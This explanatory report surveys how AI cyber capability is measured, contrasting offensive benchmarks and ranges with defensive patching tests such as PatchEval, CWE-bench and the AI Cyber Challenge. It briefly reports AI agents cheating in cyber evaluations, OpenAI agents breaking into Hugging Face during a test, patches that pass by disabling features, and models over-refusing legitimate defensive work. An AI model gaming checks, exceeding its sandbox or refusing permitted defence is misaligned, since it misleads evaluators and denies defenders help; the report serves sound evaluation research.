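# Measuring the defensive cyber capability of AI systems apart from offensive capability

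## What AI systems do in cyber defence and how they are tested

Cyber defence is the work of stopping people from making computer systems do things their owners do not allow. Before an attack, engineers find and repair flaws in software, check that the repairs work, and harden the system by changing settings, permissions and exposed services to leave attackers fewer openings. The rest of the work begins when an alarm goes off or an intruder gets in. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed machine learning for cyberdefence as a direction for safety research in 2021, and systems built on large language models can now do some of this work. Evaluators have nonetheless tested AI systems far more often on attack than on defence, though the two overlap because finding a flaw helps both attackers and defenders.

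### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what the system should not allow. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a large UC Berkeley test of AI agents, gives the example of a module named dnie that does not properly check the length of uncompressed data. Without a proper check, the data can be larger than the block of memory the program set aside for it, and the surplus overwrites whatever lies next to the block. Programmers call this a heap buffer overflow, number 122 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw.

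An expert can find a flaw by reading the code, or a machine can find it by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for failures. Memory errors often have no visible effect, so testers build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that checks memory operations and crashes the program with an error report when one goes wrong. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, has found over 13,000 flaws since 2016. Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days before fuzzing exposes a flaw in these projects. A flaw that the developers don't yet know about is called a zero-day.

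The finder then needs a proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows the flaw is real, often by crashing the program. A PoC can be tiny. In *CyberGym-E2E*, a successor to CyberGym with 920 flaws, the median PoC is 523 bytes, while the median codebase is about 613,000 lines (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026). An exploit goes further, using the flaw to gain an effect the attacker wants, such as running commands on someone else's machine.

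The developers write a patch, a change to the code meant to remove the flaw. The median patch in CyberGym-E2E changes seven lines in one file. The flaw may also get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry, a public record with its own number, though many flaws never do. Wang and colleagues' agents found 34 zero-days. By the time of the paper, four had CVE numbers and developers had patched ten.

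A patch protects only the systems on which it is installed. The exposure window is the time during which attackers can still exploit a flaw because the fix is not yet in place. Publishing the patch can make this window more dangerous because the changed lines show where the flaw is. Attackers routinely compare the old and new versions and build proof-of-concept exploits for machines that have not been updated.

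### From alert to clean-up

Suppose an attacker gets in during that window, and a monitoring program raises an alert because a server has run a command it never ran before. The alert goes to the security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems day and night. An analyst there does alert triage, which means deciding whether to close the alert or pass it on for investigation. Most of what the team sees is harmless, because real attacks are rare among all the events on a network (their base rate is low). Any detector is therefore described by both its recall (the share of real attacks that it catches) and its precision (the share of its alarms that are real).

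If the alert is real, investigators work out how the intruder got in, which accounts the intruder has taken over and which other machines are affected. They cut those machines off, disable the accounts, remove any programs the intruder left behind, restore damaged data from backups and install the missing patch. They can do harm by missing an affected machine or by shutting down a healthy one, such as a payroll server.

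### How evaluators test an agent

An agent is a model that uses tools to run commands, read the output and choose what to try next. The harness is the software that runs the model and gives it those tools, so a score reflects the model and harness together. The evaluator puts the agent in a sealed environment, usually a container with a command line, a task and a copy of the software the task concerns. An automatic check, called a verifier, determines whether the result counts as a success.

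Much of the work in building these tests goes into preventing the agent from getting the answer without solving the task. Shi and colleagues restrict the environment so that the agent cannot, for instance, alter the test script. In its benchmark, described in *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), the security company depthfirst switches off the network and removes later code history, because both could reveal the fix. Such restrictions do not always work. According to its own summary, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The same month, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

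Refusals and token budgets also affect scores. When a model or its safety filter declines a task, the score falls, but this doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. depthfirst obtained special access from the model providers to avoid such refusals. AISI caps its short tasks at 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) to keep models comparable over time, and accepts that the cap understates what they can do.

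The same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat tasks. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@4 is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in four attempts. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task scores 50% on pass@1 and about 94% on pass@4 (1 − 0.5⁴), whereas an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% on both. A higher pass@4 is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked. An attacker usually can, but a team with four candidate patches and no reliable way to check them may not be able to pick the good one.

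### The offensive tests and why they came first

The oldest format is the capture-the-flag challenge. The evaluator hides a short string, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's set of 95 narrow tasks, which has four tiers of difficulty and covers skills including web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

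CyberGym tests agents on 1,507 past flaws from 188 real software projects. In its main setting, Level 1, the agent gets the unpatched code and a text description of the flaw, and has to write a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the flaw. Level 0 withholds the description, while Levels 2 and 3 add more help, up to the patch itself. The verifier runs the PoC on the program before and after the patch, and the agent succeeds if the sanitizer reports a crash only before the patch. Human experts need around five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. CyberGym covers only memory errors in programs written mainly in C and C++, so it includes no cases of stolen passwords or badly configured servers.

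Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether an agent can string many such steps together. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network with four subnets and around 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The agent starts without credentials and must complete 32 steps to gain full control, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In a second range, "Cooling Tower", the agent attacks an industrial control system in seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

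Success in these tests is easy to verify. A system can't retrieve a random string by luck, and a crash in the right version of a program can be observed directly. A patch is harder to grade, because the program may still crash on a slightly different input, or may have stopped crashing only because the patch removed the feature. Shi and colleagues therefore needed working functionality tests for every flaw, and the two stages that built and checked those tests cut their initial pool from about 1,200 candidates to 615. The four purely defensive benchmarks in their comparison contain between 105 and 318 flaws each.

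Safety policy had the same effect. AI developers publish thresholds, defined by harm, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the wording for "Critical", a level of cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model qualifies if, with no human guiding it, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A developer can check either criterion without testing whether the model can fix anything.

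### Where offence stands in 2026

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A month later, a newer version of the model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

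AISI also tracks how long a task can be, in expert working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The margin is hard to estimate because the suite has no tasks longer than 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones on every attempt.

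However, the ranges are easy targets. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, no defender is watching, and it isn't penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI says it cannot tell from these results whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

CyberGym is nearly saturated. The best agents scored about 20% at its launch in June 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026. The improvement is real, but the scores are not exactly comparable. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) points out that Anthropic ran all 1,507 tasks, while the paper's best score, 22.0%, came from a subset of 300. Several companies now claim more than 90%. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that the last few points are mostly noise, since some "failures" come from mismatched descriptions or from PoCs that trigger a different bug. depthfirst sells security tools and has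 a rival benchmark, but its complaint is specific and plausible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes part of the confusion over whether GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview to saturated benchmarks, on which both models scored close to the maximum.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test set from 20 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 39.0% on that set, according to noze's launch commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*. In work led by human experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

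Irregular, an outside evaluator, reported more limited results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% average success on individual tasks in network attack and in vulnerability research, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two companies may define "hardened" differently. On evasion, the skill that most plainly depends on a defender being present, Astra scored 52%, barely above the 51% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

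The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

### Why defence needs a measure of its own

These numbers are little help in choosing a tool for a security team. As depthfirst observes, a defender has to cover every way in, while an attacker needs only one, and the defender has to do this without being overwhelmed by false reports. In depthfirst's tests, higher recall came with lower precision, and the stronger models found more of the real flaws largely because they reported more of everything. A capture-the-flag score would not show this trade-off, because the format doesn't penalise wrong guesses.

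The same gap affects decisions about access. OpenAI is at first limiting Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider defensive use to follow. Exploit scores indicate the risk of wider access, but the benefit depends on how much defenders can repair with the model and how quickly. Defenders may have little time, since AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI adds that this finding does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in performance.

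AISI's doubling times come from tasks in which a model identifies and exploits weaknesses, so they don't show whether defence, including repair, is keeping pace. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which will make the attack scores more realistic but will still test only the attacker. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the British technology ministry (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes trials of frontier models in government cyber defence, held on the grounds that synthetic tests give only a limited understanding. Defenders' workload is growing, with submissions of new CVEs up 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to a US government count that depthfirst cites.

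## What makes a cyber capability defensive

A lot of security work falls between writing a patch, which looks defensive, and writing ransomware, which looks offensive. People who call a skill "defensive" may be defining it by task (the work itself protects a system), by user (a defender does the work) or by effect (the world is safer when more people can do it). These definitions often classify the same skill differently.

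Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that offence or defence is "not an intrinsic characteristic" of AI and depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. Their definition of a defensive application combines design, use and effect, since people must design or use it to protect against threats and it must make society safer. This definition fits an intrusion detection system, but it doesn't settle how to classify a tool built for protection that leaves society more exposed.

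### The three definitions

A capability is defensive under a task-based definition if its output protects a system. For example, a patching task produces a changed program, which an evaluator can check without knowing who asked for the change.

Attackers sometimes do defensive work on the machines they break into. MITRE's *Exclusive Control* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes intruders who patch a compromised machine, disable its vulnerable services, strip accounts of their privileges and remove rival malware. Researchers at the security company Red Canary saw intruders patch servers running Apache ActiveMQ, a messaging program. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attacker “Patches” Vulnerability Post Exploitation to Lock Out Competition*, the intruders replaced two vulnerable files with fixed versions, which amounted to a legitimate patch. They already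 had another way back in, so the patch kept out competitors without locking them out too. It also made the machine look healthy to vulnerability scanners. A security consultant quoted in Alger (2025) warns that engineers may assume such a machine is secure, because patching systems typically keep no record of who applied a patch. A verifier would give the intruders' patch a full score. That is the right result for a test of patching skill, since the skill is the same whoever uses it.

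Under one definition, a capability is defensive if its user is a defender. Penetration testing then counts as defensive because a system's owner hires the specialists to break in and report how they did it, even though they may type the same commands as a criminal. When explaining which cyber requests the safety filters on its Claude Fable 5 model should block, Anthropic puts penetration testing and exploit development in a group it calls "high-risk dual use". It writes that the legitimate cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". But defining capabilities by user doesn't classify the skills themselves, because any skill can be defensive in one person's hands and offensive in another's.

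Judged by its effect, a capability is defensive if spreading it lowers expected harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes a shift toward defence as one that makes harms less likely and less severe. Expected harm is roughly the number of attempted attacks times the share that succeed times the average loss. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $1 million. Expected harm is then $100 million a year. A tool that halves the success rate cuts this to $50 million if the number of attempts stays the same. If the tool also lets attackers make three times as many attempts, expected harm rises to $150 million.

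These numbers are invented, but there is a reason to expect more attempts. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that most steps of a cyberattack used to require skilled people, and that using AI in their place could produce far more attacks. Whether a tool counts as defensive under this definition therefore depends on who adopts it first and what they do with it, and can change from one year to the next.

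### Five hard cases

The task definition doesn't clearly settle whether searching for unknown flaws is defensive, because a report of a flaw protects nobody by itself. As for the effect of such searches, Anthropic cites a view long held by security professionals and the US government that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm. That view doesn't cover finding a flaw and keeping it secret. Anthropic also doesn't rely on it for every search. It aims to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and treats the search for easier ones as low-risk. The same task can therefore change category when a competitor releases a better model.

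Attackers and developers both use proofs of concept (PoCs), and CyberGym-style verifiers depend on them. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), a survey of attack and defence research, covers PoC generation under both the weaponisation step of an attack and the defender's triage and forensic work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens the filters for security professionals who prove their identity, permits validating flaws in its Defense tier but requires the Red Team tier for developing exploits. This distinction is workable, though an input that crashes a program also shows an attacker where to start.

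Reading a published patch to learn what it fixed produces only an explanation. That explanation helps administrators decide how urgently to update, but it also helps attackers build exploits. Which side benefits depends mostly on timing. On the day of release, the explanation helps whichever side moves faster. Once nearly everyone has installed the patch, attackers have few targets left.

The ability to explain which log entries reveal an intruder is easier to classify as defensive. Analysts need such explanations every day. An intruder could use one to decide which entries to delete, but would still need access to the logs and the ability to change them. Anthropic lists log analysis as benign and tampering with logs as prohibited.

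Closing an unused port is among the most purely defensive tasks in security. A port is a numbered channel on which a computer accepts network connections, and closing one that nobody uses removes a way in with almost no downside. The user definition can still classify this task as offensive, because the intruders that MITRE describes also disable services. But it is hard to see how teaching more people to close ports would raise expected harm.

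| Task | By task | By user | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a patch | Defensive | Offensive if an intruder does it to keep rivals out | Defensive if owners install it before attackers exploit what it reveals |
| Penetration test ordered by the owner | Offensive | Defensive | Depends on whether the owner fixes the weaknesses, and on who else gains the skill |
| Finding an unknown flaw | Unclear | Depends on the finder | Defensive if disclosure and repair follow quickly |
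| Writing a proof of concept | Offensive, though patch checks need it | Depends on the writer | Depends on whether repair or exploitation comes first |
| Reading a published patch | Unclear | Depends on the reader | Risky while many machines lack the patch |
| Explaining which log entries reveal an intruder | Defensive | Offensive if an intruder uses it to hide | Probably defensive |
| Closing an unused port | Defensive | Offensive if an intruder does it to keep rivals out | Defensive |

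### The paired capabilities in *Asymmetry by Design*

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on how AI developers could favour defenders when they grant access to strong models, classifies cyber capabilities by pairing each of five offensive ones with a defensive counterpart. The offensive capabilities come from an analysis by Pattern Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems.

| Offensive capability | Defensive counterpart |
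|---|---|
| Gathering intelligence and scouting targets | Monitoring threats and one's own systems |
| Developing attack tools and malware | Developing and automating security tools |
| Using general and specialist tools to reach routine attack goals | Running and tuning security tools and controls |
| Staying hidden during and after an operation | Detecting, investigating and responding to threats |
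| Getting in through technical flaws or by manipulating people | Building secure software and reducing flaws and misconfigurations |

According to the paper, the list is not exhaustive and its two columns overlap heavily. Its example is automated penetration testing, which shows system owners their weak points but also lets attackers find and use them.

The table is a good checklist, but its pairs differ in kind. In the row on tool development, the two definitions differ almost only in purpose, so the same skill appears in both columns and the right label depends on the user's purpose. The row on hiding and detecting pairs opposing skills, and a model might be good at one and poor at the other, though experiments would have to show whether this happens in practice. The last row puts secure programming, repair and configuration in one cell, although each needs its own kind of test. The table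 also has no rule for placing a new task, so it doesn't settle where a proof of concept belongs.

The paper also mixes the two columns in its proposal for restricting access. It suggests rating a model from 0 to 6 in several areas, on a scale from AISI, and basing the restrictions on its highest rating. Taken literally, this means a model that reached level 5 only in threat detection would face the same restrictions as one that reached level 5 in breaking into systems.

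### Capability, refusal, access and uplift

Even when a task is labeled correctly, refusals and other factors besides skill can lower a system's score. Corsi and colleagues define "raw capability" as what a system can do with all safeguards set aside, and treat access and safeguards as separate factors. Most published scores combine all three.

A model that refuses to attack can look, from its scores alone, as if it can defend but can't attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested a range of models in one harness on both attack and defence. The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, each run three times. The defence test was the first edition of Boss of the SOC (BOTS), in which the agent searches a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4% of the points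 on the defence test but scored 0% on the attack test, because it refused all 117 runs before using a single tool.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of the 117 runs in the attack test and solved the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. After the testers' account passed an OpenAI identity check, Sol's attack score rose to 87.2%, while its defence score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. Kassianik and colleagues decline to attribute the changes to the check alone, since the date and the provider's software may also have differed. Their caution seems right, because it isn't obvious how an identity check would make a model worse at reading logs, and the defence scores of the two smaller GPT-5.6 models also fell.

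The results for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the smaller models, suggest that excluding refused runs overcorrects for refusals. Before the check, Terra refused 39 attack runs and solved 77 of the other 78 (99%). After the check, it solved 85.5% of all runs. The runs it had refused were probably harder than average, though other changes between the two dates may have contributed to the lower rate.

High scores can also mislead, because a model may already know some of the answers. BOTS has been public since 2017, and Sol earned 50.5% of the points from the questions alone, without logs or tools. Fable 5 earned 14.6% that way, so its 88.4% with logs and tools is better evidence of skill at investigation.

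Refusals also affect some defensive tasks much more than others. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but 43.8% of those about hardening, 34.3% of those about malware analysis, and none about log analysis. A comparison that counts refusals as failures would make the models look worse at hardening than at log analysis even if they were equally good at both.

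The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of the rest, counting vague answers as refusals. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. The three models date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but a model that sees only text still can't verify who is typing.

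Companies therefore check identity outside the conversation, so whether a model refuses a request depends on the access its user has been granted. Under Anthropic's program, as of October 2026, an individual researcher can apply only for the Defense tier. Organisations can also apply for the Red Team tier, and must show evidence of their security work. The same model could produce different exploit-writing scores on two accounts, even though its capability is the same. An evaluator has to record the account's tier along with the model and harness. The logs that Kassianik and colleagues used did not include the tier.

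Uplift is how much a person gains from a model over the tools they already have. In a test, it is the success rate of people working with the model minus that of similar people working without it. Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a lot of uplift. Today it would give none, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

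The uplift a model gives defenders also depends on their expertise and tools. A mediocre model may help a small firm with no security staff a great deal, while a much better one adds little for specialists with good tools. Uplift also shrinks when many of the model's answers are wrong, because the user then needs the expertise to pick out the right ones. An agent's score alone therefore doesn't show how much it would help a particular defender.

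### The definition a test can use

An evaluator can apply only the task definition directly, because they can inspect the result. For example, they can check whether a port is closed or whether a patched program still crashes on the old input. Searching for flaws, writing proofs of concept and reading patches are best labelled "shared", because counting them as defence would let a model earn a high defensive score without repairing anything.

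The user definition is needed for decisions about access, such as who may use a model to write exploits and on whose systems. The evidence for those decisions comes from identity checks and written authorisation, and a benchmark can only help by estimating what someone could do with the model.

Whether a developer should release a model widely depends on the effects of the release. A patching score helps predict those effects, but they also depend on how quickly owners install patches, how many attackers adopt the same model, and how large the losses are when attacks succeed.

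## Finding and repairing flaws in code

In most defensive tests of AI agents, the agent gets a program that contains a flaw and has to return a version without it. The skill that the score measures depends on where the flaws come from, what the evaluator tells the agent about them and what counts as a repair.

### Choosing the flaws, the hints and the pass mark

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file server that builds file paths from user input. By entering a certain path, a user can read files outside the shared directory, a flaw known as path traversal. The defender has to fix every part of the server that has this flaw, and can't just switch off downloads, because the server exists to provide them.

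Public vulnerability records are the easiest source of test flaws. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,000 CVE entries from 2015 to 2025 for flaws in Python, JavaScript or Go code. These flaws are real, but their fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Wei and colleagues also needed a working exploit test for each flaw and allowed two hours to get one running. They managed this for 230 of the 1,000, so the set probably has a smaller share of hard-to-reproduce flaws than real software does.

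An evaluator can instead inject flaws into real code, either by transplanting a known flaw from another project or by writing a new one. The AI system then can't get the answer from a published patch, but the flaws may not resemble those programmers make by accident. The AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, mostly used handmade flaws modelled on past ones. *SoK*, a review of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports that a few of these were backdoors that the correct repair simply deleted, and that they were marked with a "flag" string, which real flaws don't have.

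The next decision is what to tell the agent. Suppose the file server's flaw is in its download page. An agent that gets only the code has to work out what the server should forbid before it can look for violations. With a threat model, which states who might attack the system and what they must not be able to do, the agent only has to look for violations. A description such as "path traversal in the download page" tells the agent where to look, so it may never check the upload page. If the agent also gets a request that triggers the flaw, it can resend that request after every edit until the attack fails. An agent that gets the faulty lines only has to rewrite them, which tests programming more than auditing.

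A test of a patch must check that the program still works as well as that the flaw is fixed. Otherwise, an agent could pass by disabling the feature that contains the flaw, such as downloads. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote 53 patches that stopped the exploit, but 12 of them failed the program's functionality tests. Some patches are still wrong even when they pass both checks.

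### What hints are worth

Wei and colleagues measured the effect of hints by giving agents the same 230 flaws with different amounts of information. In the standard setting, the agent got the vulnerable functions, the CVE description, the type of weakness and an example of a similar past flaw. SWE-Agent, a harness running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did best, repairing 53 flaws (23%). It repaired 32 when it had to find the functions itself, and 30 when it had the functions but not the description or the example. OpenHands, another harness running the same model, repaired only six fewer without the location and one fewer without the description. Hints evidently help an agent less when it can find the same information itself.

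Pointing models to the wrong lines of code reduced the number of repairs they made. Three models averaged 46.3 repairs when they were given the whole vulnerable function, 54.3 when they were also given the exact lines to change, and 42.7 when they were instead pointed to lines more than five lines away from the right ones.

Feedback helped most. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 52 repairs in one try, 122 when it could revise its patch over five rounds, and 134 with ten. But the feedback, such as compiler errors and exploits that still worked, came from the same checks used to grade the repairs. A developer who has a reliable exploit test can work the same way, but public ones are rare. *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 4.1% of 75,807 CVEs had a public test demonstrating the flaw within a year of disclosure.

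PatchEval scores have since risen sharply. In 2025, the best agent given a description of each flaw but not its location repaired 43 of the 230 flaws (19%). In October 2026, *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported 87.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the OpenCode harness, also without the location. Some of that rise must be skill, but the fixes are more likely to have been in newer models' training data, and the *EviRepair* agents had up to five hours per task. The harness also mattered, since the same model scored 78.3% in OpenAI's Codex.

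On CWE-bench, where the agent gets no description of the flaw, the same model and harness scored 57.6%. The missing description can't account for the whole 30-point gap, because the flaws are different and the time limit was one hour instead of five. Tran and colleagues come closer to isolating the description's effect by giving the agent only the locations of 169 PatchEval flaws. A single agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repaired about 57% of them. The flaws, and whatever the model remembered of their fixes, were largely the same as in the 87.8% result, so the description probably accounts for much of the difference. The description may also have helped the model recall a published fix.

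Agents can recover part of the missing information by investigating the code. Tran and colleagues had one agent trace the code's structure, another infer what its developers intended and a third try to write an exploit test, then combined the agents' findings. This raised the repair rate from about 57% to 71.6%.

A crash report helps more with some flaws than with others. Shi, Liu and colleagues also used SEC-bench, a set of 300 flaws whose repair tasks include crash reports from a sanitizer. For a heap buffer overflow, the program usually crashes at the line that needs fixing, and all the systems did well. In a use-after-free, the program crashes when it touches memory it has already released, but the mistake may be far away in the code, where the program released that memory. The researchers' own system, which has separate agents gather evidence about the flaw and check it for consistency,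 made its largest gains on flaws like these.

ZeroDayBench, a 2026 test by Nancy Lau and co-authors, has 22 tasks with injected flaws in six languages and gives agents one of five levels of information, according to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. Varying the information while keeping the flaws fixed is the right way to measure how much hints help, and injecting the flaws makes it less likely that an agent is recalling a fix. However, a single task changes the ZeroDayBench score by 4.5 percentage points, so the score is coarser than that of PatchEval, which has ten times as many tasks.

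| Test | Where the flaws come from | What the agent gets besides the code | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchEval | Public CVE records | A description, and in some settings the location | Repair a known flaw |
| SEC-bench | Public CVE records and OSS-Fuzz | Sanitizer output | Trace a crash to its cause and repair it |
| CyberGym-E2E | Past OSS-Fuzz flaws | Nothing | Find and repair memory errors |
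| ZeroDayBench | Injected | One of five levels of information | Depends on the level |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Mostly injected | In most tasks, the recent change that may contain the flaw | Find, prove and repair flaws, and judge other tools' reports |
| CWE-bench | Injected | A threat model | Find and repair flaws of many types |

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Zhang and colleagues call it the largest competition so far for autonomous systems that use recent AI to find and repair flaws. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, also tested autonomous systems, but it focused on exploiting compiled programs rather than repairing real open-source software. Seven of the AI Cyber Challenge's 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. Each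 team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in open-source projects written in C and Java. Of the 48 scored tasks, 16 involved flaws that could be anywhere in the project, and 32 required the system to examine a recent change to the code.

A proof that a flaw existed earned one to two points and a working patch three to six, with more for faster submissions. Judging correctly whether a code scanner's report was real earned up to one point. Teams could also bundle a proof, a patch and a report that concerned the same flaw, which gained them up to seven points if the links were right and cost them up to seven if they were wrong. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, gives the formula for each task:

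Task score = accuracy multiplier × (discovery + repair + report assessment + bundles)

The multiplier was meant to discourage guessing, but the penalty was small. According to Zhang and colleagues, a team whose submissions were 50% accurate lost about 6% of its points on that task, and one at 40% lost 13%. (Both figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of accurate submissions.) The penalty still decided second place. Only 31.7% of the patches from the security company Theori were accurate, so it lost 16.3 points to the penalty and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, another security company.

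In the semifinal, a team needed its own proof of a flaw before it could earn points for a patch, so a system that was good at repair but poor at discovery scored badly on both. To measure repair separately, the organisers changed this rule for the final and tested each patch against the proofs that all the teams had found.

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but its correction at the foot of the page shows it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

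The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, which help show whether the planted ones were typical. DARPA counted 18 real flaws and 11 patches in August 2025, while Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the competition database, count 25 and 12. On either count, the teams patched a smaller share of the real flaws they found than of the planted ones. The numbers are small, though, and the programming language seems to matter. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches for the 12 real flaws found in Java projects and none for the six found in C projects.

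DARPA's best-known figure from the contest is a cost of about $152 per task. The presentation defines this as the cost of any one success, whether a proof, a patch, a report assessment or a bundle, so it is not the price of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes. That count must include repeats, because seven teams could not get that many from these flaws otherwise. One team's system submitted over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws patched gives about $8,300 each, but this overstates what a single user would pay, because seven teams were paying to do the same work.

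It is uncertain how well the final measured skill, because so many systems broke down. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to stability. They suspect that one project, the network analyser Wireshark, stalled two of the leading systems because its compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Several of the review's authors were on Team Atlanta, but this explanation gives little credit to their own team's techniques.

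Zhang and colleagues also tried basic tools on the same 63 planted flaws, and ordinary fuzzing found 34 of them. The coding agent Claude Code, in a version from August 2025, correctly patched 33 over three runs when it was given the crashing input and the crash report. A single standard technique could therefore find or patch about half the flaws, and the final rewarded systems that could apply such techniques reliably across dozens of projects. The teams found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing missed, 15 of them in tasks that showed the teams the recent change as a hint.

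### CWE-bench

CWE-bench gives the agent far less information. Its November 2026 version has 250 tasks covering 185 types of weakness and eight programming languages. To make a task, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues take an open-source project that has a real CVE and inject new flaws into it. The agent is asked to audit the project and gets a description of the system and its threat model. It isn't told what type of weakness to look for, where it is or how many places contain it. It has an hour and no internet access.

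The verifier computes a reward from two checks:

R = S × F

S is 1 if the patched program blocks the exploits for the injected flaws, and F is 1 if its existing functions still pass their tests. Otherwise each is 0. The reward is the product of S and F, so it is 0 unless both are 1. On the file server, an agent that fixes nine of the ten vulnerable pages gets S = 0 if an exploit still works on the tenth. This is strict, but an attacker would also need only one vulnerable page. An agent that disables downloads gets S = 1 but F = 0, so its reward is also 0.

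Eleven agents made four attempts at each task. The table gives the results for the top six and for the lowest scorer.

| Model | Harness | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | OpenCode | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Antigravity | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
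| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| Grok 4.7 | OpenCode | 54.7% | 71.2% | $2.97 |
| GLM 5.3 | OpenCode | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

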